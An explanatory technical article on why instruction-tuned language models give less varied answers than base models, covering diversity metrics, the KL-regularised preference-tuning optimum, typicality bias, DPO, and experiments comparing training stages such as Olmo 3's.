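# Low output diversity in tuned language models: a clue for detection and a source of shared failure

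## What output diversity is and how it is measured

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its output diversity is how much its answers to the same request differ in wording or meaning. Asked twenty times for a bedtime story, a model may write twenty unrelated stories, or twenty about a small fox who learns to share. The models behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have had extra training to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. This usually makes their answers less varied than those of the raw models their developers started from.

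If a model keeps repeating the same phrases or program structures, an editor or a security team might use that repetition to recognise AI-produced text, code or attacks. That narrowness could also lead to shared failure, because organisations that rely on models that behave alike for their decisions might all make the same mistake at once, where separate human staffs would have made different ones.

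### How a base model becomes an assistant

Developers build an assistant in stages, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents all of them for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The first stages produce a base model, which is trained only to predict text. The Olmo 3 base models learned from up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), then from 100 billion more chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and code, and then from long documents. A base model continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since lists of questions are also common on the web.

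The next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to imitate example answers to requests. People write some of these answers, but often a stronger model generates them. This is called distillation, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists it among the standard recipes for reasoning models.

Preference tuning then raises the probability of answers that people prefer or that a model of their judgements scores highly. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, developers fit a "reward model" that predicts those comparisons, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the scores that the reward model gives its answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs of better and worse answers. It needs neither the reward model nor the reinforcement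 learning loop, according to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers.

Many recent models are also trained with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model attempts a math problem or a program many times, a checker compares each result with the known answer or runs tests on the code, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. In its pure form, this training doesn't use human preferences.

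"Tuned model" therefore means any model that has been through SFT, preference tuning or both. The sequence of stages also varies. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the recipe of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, as SFT, reinforcement learning, a second round of SFT on the model's own best outputs, and reinforcement learning again. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the report on a model meant to run on a user's own device, describes a round of distillation between SFT and reinforcement learning. Comparing a base model with a finished assistant doesn't show which of these steps changed the diversity of the answers. To find out, researchers need copies of the model saved between stages. The Olmo team is one of the few developers that publish them.

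### How sampling picks an answer

At every step, a language model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Two runs of the same request can therefore produce different answers, which diverge at the first token drawn differently.

The main control on this draw is temperature, a number *T* that divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. If $z_i$ is the raw score of token *i*, its probability is

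$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model is asked to "Suggest something to do on a rainy Sunday", and at temperature 1 it gives "Bake" an 80% chance of being the first word and "Visit" a 20% chance. The split becomes 94 to 6 at temperature 0.5 and 67 to 33 at temperature 2. Close to zero, the model picks "Bake" virtually every time. Temperature has less effect when training has already put nearly all the probability on one word. If "Bake" starts at 99.9%, it still has about 97% at temperature 2, and a temperature high enough to make "Visit" common again also produces nonsense.

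Other settings exclude improbable tokens. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) describes the two common ones. Top-k sampling draws only from the *k* most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, draws only from the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Both reduce variety to improve quality.

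Measured diversity depends on both the model and its settings. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew sixteen answers per request from every model at temperature 0.6. They used this temperature even for the base model, whose recommended setting is 1.0, so that a difference in settings would not be mistaken for a difference in training. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, drew fifty answers per request at temperature 1.0. Raw scores from studies with such different settings are not directly comparable.

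### Counting words and counting ideas

Suppose the rainy-Sunday request, put to a model four times, brings these answers:

- Bake some bread.
- Bake some bread.
- Bake some rolls.
- Visit a museum.

The simplest measure is the share of distinct word sequences. The four answers contain eight pairs of neighbouring words, five of them distinct, so the share is 5/8, or 0.63. Researchers often average this share over sequences of one to five words. The share falls as texts get longer, because long texts reuse common words, so some studies correct for length. Karouzos and colleagues, for example, divide the number of distinct sequences by the number expected in a text of the same length drawn at random from the vocabulary.

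Embedding similarity is meant to measure how close answers are in meaning. A separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with related meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two lists is 1 when the directions match and near 0 when the texts have nothing in common. To use invented but plausible figures, the two identical answers might score 1, bread and rolls 0.9, and any baking answer against the museum 0.3. The scores for the six pairs then add up to 3.7, and their mean is 0.62. Some papers report one minus this mean and call it a distance.

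Shannon entropy works on categories, so somebody, or another model, must first sort the answers by idea. Here three are about baking and one is about a museum. With $p_i$ as the share of each category,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i = -(0.75\ln 0.75 + 0.25\ln 0.25) = 0.56$$

Entropy is zero when every answer falls into one category and highest when the answers spread evenly. A value like 0.56 is hard to interpret, so many researchers raise *e* to that power to get the effective number of answers. Here it is 1.75, which means the four answers are as varied as 1.75 equally common ideas would be. Ecologists have long counted species this way, and *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) adapts the idea to answers that nobody has sorted into categories. The score takes the table of similarities between all pairs, divides it by the number of answers, and computes the table's eigenvalues, which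 are numbers that add up to one. It then treats them as if they were the categories' shares. For the invented similarities above, the result is about 1.9, a little more than 1.75 because bread and rolls now count as slightly different ideas.

Two more sets of answers show how far wording and meaning can come apart.

| Answers | Distinct word pairs | Mean similarity (invented) | Entropy | Effective number of ideas |
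|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bake some bread. Bake some bread. Bake some rolls. Visit a museum. | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 1.75 |
| Bake some bread. Make a loaf. Try home baking. Cook fresh rolls. | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0 | 1 |
| Bake some bread. Visit a museum. Call your sister. Watch old films. | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.39 | 4 |

The bottom two rows get the same perfect score for wording, yet one contains a single idea and the other contains four. The wording measure even ranks the all-baking row above the top row, although the top row includes a museum. In an example from Tevet and Berant, crowd workers reply to someone who asks what happened in the first twenty minutes. One set of five replies says "not much" in five ways, while the other ranges from "everything" to a rebuke for being late. Counts of word sequences do not distinguish the two sets. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*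 (2025) likewise reports low agreement between measures of form and measures of content.

Measures of diversity in meaning also give conflicting results. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) collects 21 measures that use embeddings and separates three things such a measure might respond to: how many kinds of answer there are, how evenly the answers are spread over them, and how far apart the kinds are. According to *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025), entropy combines the number of kinds with their evenness, while average pairwise distance belongs with measures of how far apart they are. Average pairwise distance also rises more slowly as variety grows. With two, four and eight equally common and wholly unrelated kinds of answer, the chance that two random answers differ is 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8, while the effective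 number of kinds doubles at each step.

The effective number can be the same for sets of answers that a user would consider quite different. It is about 2 when a model gives two answers equally often, and also when 170 of 200 answers are identical and the other 30 are split evenly among six alternatives. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore read the effective number alongside the share of the most common answer.

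None of these scores measures the quality of an answer. A model that produces gibberish scores as very diverse, and a base model that gets sums wrong in ten different ways will score as more diverse than a tuned one that gets them right. Where a task has checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues compute diversity twice, once over all the answers and once over the correct ones. Some requests, such as a question about the boiling point of water, should have low diversity.

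### Four kinds of sameness

People who complain that AI systems are "all the same" may mean any of four things. An example about restaurants in an unfamiliar town, and the people who recommend them, can illustrate all four.

Within-model repetition is one model giving similar answers when users ask it the same thing many times. Two models can each do this and still give different answers from each other, just as two friends can each recommend one restaurant to everyone but choose different restaurants.

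Cross-model similarity is different models giving similar answers to the same request. In the same way, guidebooks from two rival publishers might rank the same restaurant first, perhaps because their authors read the same reviews or because the restaurant is good. The publishers are still separate businesses, and one can go bankrupt while the other keeps selling its book. Two companies' assistants can likewise give near-identical advice while running on separate models in separate data centres.

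Two firms can depend on the same supplier without making the same errors. If they rent the same model, one to summarise contracts and the other to sort complaints, an outage would stop both firms' work, but their errors on an ordinary day could be unrelated.

Correlated errors are mistakes that fall on the same cases more often than independent mistakes would. For example, two guidebooks might both send readers to a restaurant that closed last spring because their authors copied the same outdated directory. The books can share this error even if they have different printers and different favourites. Two guidebooks that agree on every page because every page is right have no correlated errors.

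Recognising AI output depends mostly on repetition and cross-model similarity, while shared failure depends on common suppliers and correlated errors, so evidence on one question does not automatically apply to the other. "Monoculture" can mean either that many products depend on one model or that they depend on different models that behave alike. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, use "monoculture collapse" to mean that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with a language model, are vulnerable to the same inputs because they use similar models. This definition combines a cause (similar models) with an effect (shared weaknesses), and the link between them needs separate evidence.

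### Similar compared with what?

Two answers to the same request already share a topic, usually a language, and often a length and a tone, all of which raise their similarity score. A mean similarity of 0.8 may therefore be less notable than it sounds. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that homogeneity is a comparative property, so a similarity threshold is not a measurement without a reference distribution. This reference is called a null baseline, the amount of agreement to expect if nothing unusual were going on. Where the threshold should lie is disputed.

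The baseline determines what a study can conclude. Answers to unrelated requests, such as a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about oxygen, are a weak baseline because almost any two answers to the same request will be more alike. A stricter baseline uses answers to the same request that express different ideas, which shows how much similarity comes from the request alone. For measuring the effect of tuning, the natural comparison is the base model under the same sampling settings.

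Testing whether models give less varied answers than people requires a human baseline, because people repeat one another too. Many people would complete "as busy as a" with "bee". *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), for example, compares models' answers with human answers to the same prompts, and measures similarity within one model separately from similarity between models. Human baselines have become harder to collect because crowd workers may paste in a chatbot's answer.

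Shared errors need a different kind of baseline. If two systems each get 10% of cases wrong and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of cases. A joint failure rate of 3% could come from a hidden link between them, but it could also arise because some cases are hard even for systems with nothing in common, so a fair baseline has to account for difficulty. For detection, the baseline is human work of the same kind. A phrase that appears in half of a model's cover letters doesn't help identify the model's writing if it also appears in half of the cover letters people write.

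## Why preference tuning concentrates a model's answers: the theory

Preference tuning rewards a model for answers that score well and penalises it for drifting far from its starting point. The reward and penalty combine into one formula, which has an exact solution. In that solution, the model can give one answer almost every time even if it scores only slightly higher than the alternatives. This can happen even when the raters are careful and the training works perfectly.

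### The objective and its optimum

Let $\pi(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a model gives answer *y* to request *x*. Standard RLHF searches for the model $\pi$ with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward, the average of the scores *r* that the model's answers receive. In RLHF these scores come from the reward model. The second term compares the model with a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the copy that came out of SFT. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

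$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

which is zero when both models give every answer the same probability. It grows as the new model shifts probability to answers that the reference model rarely gives. The number β sets the price of that shift.

Without the KL penalty, the best strategy is to give only the top-scoring answer. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, imagine that 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. A reward model that captures this split exactly will score the first answer slightly higher, so a model trained only to maximise reward will give it every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats this "distribution collapse" as a flaw in the objective itself. The penalty counteracts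 the collapse and also helps keep the text coherent.

Finding the optimum takes two steps. First, put everything inside one average over the model's own answers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r-\beta\ln\pi+\beta\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}\big]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\ln\pi-\ln\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}\big)\big]$$

Then let $Z(x)$ be the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ over all answers, and divide by it so that the probabilities add up to one:

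$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective now equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\ln Z(x)$. The second term doesn't depend on the model, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so the best model is $\pi^*$. It gives each answer a probability proportional to the answer's probability before tuning times exp(reward/β).

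Suppose a model gives two answers 50% of the time each, and their rewards are 1.0 and 0.8. The optimum depends heavily on β:

| β | How many times likelier the first answer becomes | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% | 2% |

A reward gap of 0.2 represents a weak preference. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers the first of two answers is $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$. For a gap of 0.2, that chance is 55%. At β = 0.1, a model tuned on this preference gives the preferred answer 88% of the time. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) calculates a more extreme case. At β = 0.001, which the paper describes as a common setting, a reward gap of only 0.1 makes the better answer more than 10<sup>43</sup>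 times as likely as the other.

### Equally good answers

Many requests have several answers that deserve the same score. A math problem may have two valid methods, and a checker typically gives 1 to any correct solution and 0 to any wrong one. Dividing the optimum for one answer by the optimum for another gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$$

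With equal rewards the last factor is 1, so the old proportions survive at any value of β.

Suppose the reference model solves a geometry problem by one method in 45% of attempts, by a second method in 3%, and gets it wrong in the other 52%. At β = 0.1, the ideal tuned model is almost never wrong, and uses the first method about 94% of the time and the second about 6%. The second method's share doubles because the errors are gone, but the first is still fifteen times as common. Lowering β doesn't change that ratio. To make the two methods equally common, the reward for the second would have to be higher by β times the logarithm of fifteen, or 0.27 here. GX-Chen and colleagues' training method addresses this by adding that kind of bonus to good answers that the reference model rarely gives.

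They also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. According to the formula, the model should keep its original proportions of 1s and 2s at the optimum. Instead, all but one of the standard runs, across a range of β values, ended with the model giving only one number, usually 1, which the base model already gave more often.

A likely reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens the answers a model produces. If two answers are equally good, the more frequent one gets more reinforcement, and its lead can grow while training is still correcting the model's errors. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure towards a few outcomes to maximising expected reward. On that account, the KL penalty only opposes this pressure, and developers have to tune it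 carefully.

### Split opinions and preference collapse

The same formula shows what happens when raters disagree. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, consider two competing answers and let *p* be the share of raters who prefer a given one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$$

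They put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the share of raters who prefer each answer to a power between 10 and 100. If 80% of raters prefer one answer and 20% the other, a model that initially gave both equally often will give the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time at β = 0.1. The effect applies to word choice as well as political opinions. Even if raters were almost indifferent between two synonyms, the trained model would nearly always use the same one.

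Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a model virtually disregards minority preferences. They focus on a different cause, the reference model. At β = 1 the formula doesn't amplify the raters' shares, but it still multiplies them by the reference model's proportions. If a user asks for a drink suggestion, 60% of raters prefer tea to coffee, and the reference model suggests coffee 99 times as often as tea, the optimum at β = 1 is still 98.5% coffee. At β = 0.05 it is 97% tea. Some β in between would match the raters' 60%, but that value would be different for another pair of drinks.

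A perfect reward model wouldn't solve this, because the scores in the example are already right. Xiao and colleagues also sampled pairs of answers from two reference models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that one answer in a pair was often vastly more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length contributes, since a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks with every token added. This makes their measurement hard to interpret as a loss of ideas, because a particular long answer may be very improbable while hundreds of close variants expressing the same thought are together quite probable.

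Researchers disagree about how much the KL penalty contributes to the loss of diversity. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) identifies the direction of the divergence as a plausible cause. Standard RLHF uses "reverse" KL, which averages over the new model's answers, and many researchers expected "forward" KL, which averages over the reference model's answers, to preserve more variety. GX-Chen and colleagues show that either version can have a varied or narrow optimum, and that the penalty's strength and the size of the reward gaps matter more than the direction.

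Slocum and colleagues blame the penalty for another reason. A single setting controls both how strongly the penalty keeps the model close to the reference and how strongly it rewards the model for spreading its answers out. Their alternative weights the two separately, and with the right weight on spread, the model reproduces the raters' split (still multiplied by a factor from the reference model). The formula supports them on this point, but it doesn't show that the penalty causes the narrowing, because removing the penalty altogether would leave only the top-scoring answer.

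Amplifying the majority preference may also filter out rating errors. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in the dataset they used, and that much of this is probably random error. If so, a model that reproduced every split would also reproduce the mistakes. They got their best results at a setting between standard tuning and exact proportionality.

### Do raters favour familiar text?

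So far the rewards have been an honest record of quality or opinion. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that they also contain a "typicality bias": raters give higher marks to text that feels familiar. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after repeated exposure, and that they judge easily processed statements as truer. Zhang and colleagues use the base model's own probability as a stand-in for familiarity and write the reward as

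$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

plus a noise term that cancels later. Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real usefulness of the answer and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

If α is above zero, training raises the reference model's probabilities to a power greater than 1, so equally good answers no longer keep their original proportions. Suppose the reference model tells four equally useful jokes with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the power is 2. The squares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.30, so the new probabilities are about 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03. The rarest joke has lost two thirds of its share, and the effective number of jokes has dropped from 3.6 to 2.9. As the power increases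 further, the probability of the most common joke approaches 1.

To test whether raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings, the answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to be rated more helpful. Their estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65 with two different base models, each with a standard error of 0.07. When the difference in probability between an answer and its alternative rose from one standard deviation below average to one above, the answer's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points. In four other datasets, raters preferred the more probable answer 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance.

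This is good evidence that preferred text tends to be probable, but weaker evidence that familiarity is the reason. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, organisation or tone, and clear writing may be both more probable and more helpful. Most of the four further datasets had no separate correctness ratings, so Zhang and colleagues compared answers there without matching them on correctness. In one of the four, GPT-4 made the judgements instead of people.

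The estimates also can't be put directly into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Inserting 0.57 at β = 0.1 would suggest a power of 6.7. If all answers are 100 tokens long, converting to the whole-answer scale divides α by 100, which gives a power of about 1.06 at β = 0.1 and about 1.6 at β = 0.01. So the bias may be real but account for only part of the narrowing.

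More data wouldn't remove the reward model's bias toward conventional answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that a reward model can estimate the raters' preferences perfectly and still reproduce their bias toward such answers.

Reward models might add their own bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports signs that reward models favour text typical of the model families that dominate their training data, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Language models now often replace human raters, so the bias could reinforce itself if tuning made a model prefer predictable text and developers then used that model as a judge. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested for this effect in two families of 7-billion-parameter models. They had copies from successive training stages compare 200 pairs of short stories written by the other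 family. Tuning had made both families' stories more predictable, but when judges were asked which story was better, it did not shift any judge's choices towards the more predictable one by as much as one percentage point. With only ten writing prompts, the data cannot rule out a shift of up to about five points on the most unequal pairs.

### Verbalized Sampling as a prompting method

Zhang and colleagues argue that if tuning pushes a model towards the most typical response to a request, the user can ask for something whose typical response is varied. For example, a request for five jokes about coffee brings a typical list of jokes instead of the single most typical one. Verbalized Sampling also asks for the probability of each joke, on the theory that the typical response will then resemble the spread of jokes in the training text. Their proof that this can work assumes that the model states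 those probabilities accurately.

In one example, a model asked directly for a joke about cars gave the same pun about a fork in the road all five times. With Verbalized Sampling, which asks for a list of answers with their probabilities, it gave five different jokes. Across poems, stories and jokes, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse in meaning as direct requests did. Human raters scored pairs of jokes from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), and the score rose from 1.83 with direct requests to 3.01 with Verbalized Sampling. A plain request for a list already reached 2.93, so the stated probabilities added little for jokes. They added more for poems, which scored 1.90 with direct requests, 2.07 with lists and 2.39 with Verbalized Sampling.

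The method uses more tokens per request, and smaller models gain less from it and sometimes write worse. Researchers dispute whether it improves on simpler prompts, and *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found it no better than asking for many answers at once. Its successes show that a tuned model can still produce many of the answers it seldom gives, but not that typicality bias made those answers rare. The same prompt would also help if small reward gaps or split opinions were the cause.

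### Why DPO can miss the same target

DPO aims at the same optimum as RLHF. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced it, solves the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, so the awkward term $\beta\ln Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can compute directly from a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

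$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here σ is the function $1/(1+e^{-u})$, which turns a difference into a probability. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the reference model in the two fractions imposes the KL constraint implicitly. The sharpening and the result for split opinions therefore apply to DPO as well as to RLHF.

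In practice, the two methods can produce different results. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probability of the two answers, so it can improve while both become less likely. Suppose each starts at 10%, and training takes the preferred answer to 8% and the rejected one to 1%. The loss has improved, but the preferred answer is less common and 11 points of probability have moved to answers that no rater compared. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. Karouzos and colleagues list it among the known mechanisms, along with an imbalance in DPO's updates that suppresses rejected answers.

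Standard DPO also learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, whereas RLHF scores new answers from the model as it changes. Xiao and colleagues cite this mismatch between old data and new behaviour as a possible reason for DPO's weaker results in some comparisons. Having few ratings per pair can concentrate the model's answers further. If only one rater has judged each pair, every preference looks unanimous, and a flexible enough model can keep lowering the loss by pushing the rejected answer's probability towards zero, even if half of all raters would have preferred that answer.

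### What the formula leaves open

The optimum is where training would end if it ran to completion, but developers stop it earlier, so no real run reaches a ratio of 10<sup>43</sup>. Xiao and colleagues accept that early stopping reduces the bias, though it can't remove it while the target remains skewed. But the runs that should have produced both 1 and 2 show that stopping early doesn't guarantee more variety than the optimum has.

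Some developers drop the KL penalty. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 has none. Without the penalty, the formula no longer applies. If a checker gives every correct answer the same reward, any mixture of correct answers earns the same reward, whether the model always gives one solution or spreads its answers evenly over all of them. The details of the training algorithm then determine which mixture the model reaches.

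This mathematics doesn't cover SFT either, because SFT imitates examples rather than maximising a reward. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that SFT has no built-in tendency to narrow a model's answers. Depending on the model and the dataset, the answers can be less or more varied than the examples. But Karouzos and colleagues measured large losses of diversity at this stage in some models, so the theory of preference tuning can't explain the whole difference between a base model and an assistant.

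The theory also doesn't determine how varied the base model's answers were before tuning. In tests by Karouzos and colleagues, sixteen answers from the Olmo 3 base model were equivalent, by the Vendi score, to only about 3.4 distinct answers on average, and to 6.9 for story prompts. These tests used a temperature below the recommended one. The formula multiplies the base model's probabilities, so an answer that the base model almost never gives can remain rare even if no rater objects to it.

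## Training experiments: which stage reduces diversity

Experiments that compare copies of a model from successive training stages show that SFT can remove more diversity than preference tuning, depending on the examples used, and that base models already lean towards some of the answers that assistants repeat. The formula for preference tuning implies that this stage also concentrates a model's answers, and early observers blamed it for the repetition in assistants.

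### A mistaken diagnosis

In 2022, users of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, noticed that its answers were oddly predictable. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it gave 97 far more often than any other number. Asked whether bugs are real, it often replied that the question had no simple answer. An older base model, davinci, gave much more varied replies. Researchers online called the effect "mode collapse" and blamed RLHF, because they believed OpenAI had used it to train text-davinci-002.

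OpenAI had in fact used a form of SFT. Its documentation from late November 2022 describes training on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that raters scored 7 out of 7. Davinci was also the wrong base model for the comparison, since text-davinci-002 was built from code-davinci-002. OpenAI did use RLHF for the next version, text-davinci-003, and the preference for 97 disappeared in that model. Across four requests for random numbers, neither tuned model's answers were consistently less varied than those of code-davinci-002.

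None of this ruled out RLHF as a cause of low diversity. In an earlier accident at OpenAI, researchers had trained a GPT model too hard to produce positive text, and its stories ended at wedding parties however they began. But outsiders could compare only finished models and had to guess how OpenAI had trained them.

### SFT against RLHF

For *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues trained their own summarisation models. They started from LLaMA 7B, an open base model from Meta, and taught it to summarise Reddit posts with about 120,000 example summaries. They then applied RLHF, using about 64,000 human comparisons. Each version wrote sixteen summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1.

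GPT-4 judged the RLHF summaries better than the SFT summaries, but they varied much less in wording and in embedding distance. A third measure uses a classifier to judge whether a sentence from one summary contradicts or follows from a sentence in another. By this measure, the RLHF summaries disagreed with one another about as much as the SFT summaries did.

RLHF also made summaries of different posts slightly more alike. To test whether the reward model alone caused this, Kirk and colleagues drew sixteen summaries of each post from the SFT model and kept the one with the highest reward. These summaries varied across posts about as much as ordinary SFT summaries, or more, in wording and embedding distance. Selecting high-reward summaries was therefore not enough to reduce diversity across posts, which fell only when the model was trained to earn higher rewards.

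When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty by raising β, both quality and diversity fell. This conflicts with the formula for the optimum, in which a stronger penalty should keep the model closer to its more varied starting point. They did not find out why.

They saw no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF models that follow general instructions. They suspect their measures, which suit texts of about a sentence, don't work well on longer answers. Their experiment shows that RLHF made the summaries less diverse than SFT had, but because they left the base model out of the diversity comparison, it doesn't show how much diversity SFT had already removed.

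*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) followed the steps of a typical pipeline and separated two kinds of diversity, the evenness of next-token probabilities and the variation among finished answers. SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently. A model may choose among many words as it writes, for example, yet end every story with a wedding. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the results for creative tasks suggest that the reward step caused the loss of diversity.

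### Games that reward unpredictability

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the Llama 3.1 base model with versions tuned using Tülu 3, an open training recipe that applies SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. When asked for a random integer from 0 to 10, all the tuned models gave 7 much too often. The base model also gave 7 most often, but by a far smaller margin. Of the tuned models, the SFT version came closest to an even spread.

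West and Potts also had the models play rock paper scissors, and a version of hide and seek with seven hiding places, against a program that could see the probability the model gave each move. The program always played the best reply to the model's most likely move, so any predictability lowered the model's score. The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. A player choosing uniformly at random would average 0 at rock paper scissors and about 71 at hide and seek.

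| Training so far | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| SFT and DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |

In hide and seek, SFT caused the largest drop, 52 points for the smaller model and 45 for the larger one. In rock paper scissors, DPO caused a drop at least twice as large as SFT did. Which stage reduces diversity most therefore depends on the game, even for the same models. Even the base models were far from random, and when asked for a single random number, the 70B models spread their picks less evenly than the 8B models.

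In a small poetry contest, the base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics but the most pleasant poem on none. Raters' overall preference correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). If the raters who supply preference data share these tastes, training on their choices does little to reward originality.

### Three training routes from one base model

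Karouzos and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of stages, using the copies that the Olmo team publishes. They tested thirteen 7-billion-parameter models on fifteen tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and questions on contested topics. They measured diversity using distinct word sequences, average embedding distance, the Vendi score and a contradiction test like the one Kirk and colleagues used.

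All thirteen models share one base model, but the Olmo team trained them by different routes:

- **Think** models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT data contain about 2.3 million reasoning examples from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks follow.
- **Instruct** models answer directly. Their SFT starts from the Think model's SFT copy and uses about 2.2 million further examples from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, without the reasoning. They then go through DPO and reinforcement learning too.
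- **RL-Zero** models skip SFT and DPO. The team applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

The next table gives the share of the base model's embedding diversity that remained after each stage, averaged over the fifteen tasks.

| Route | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

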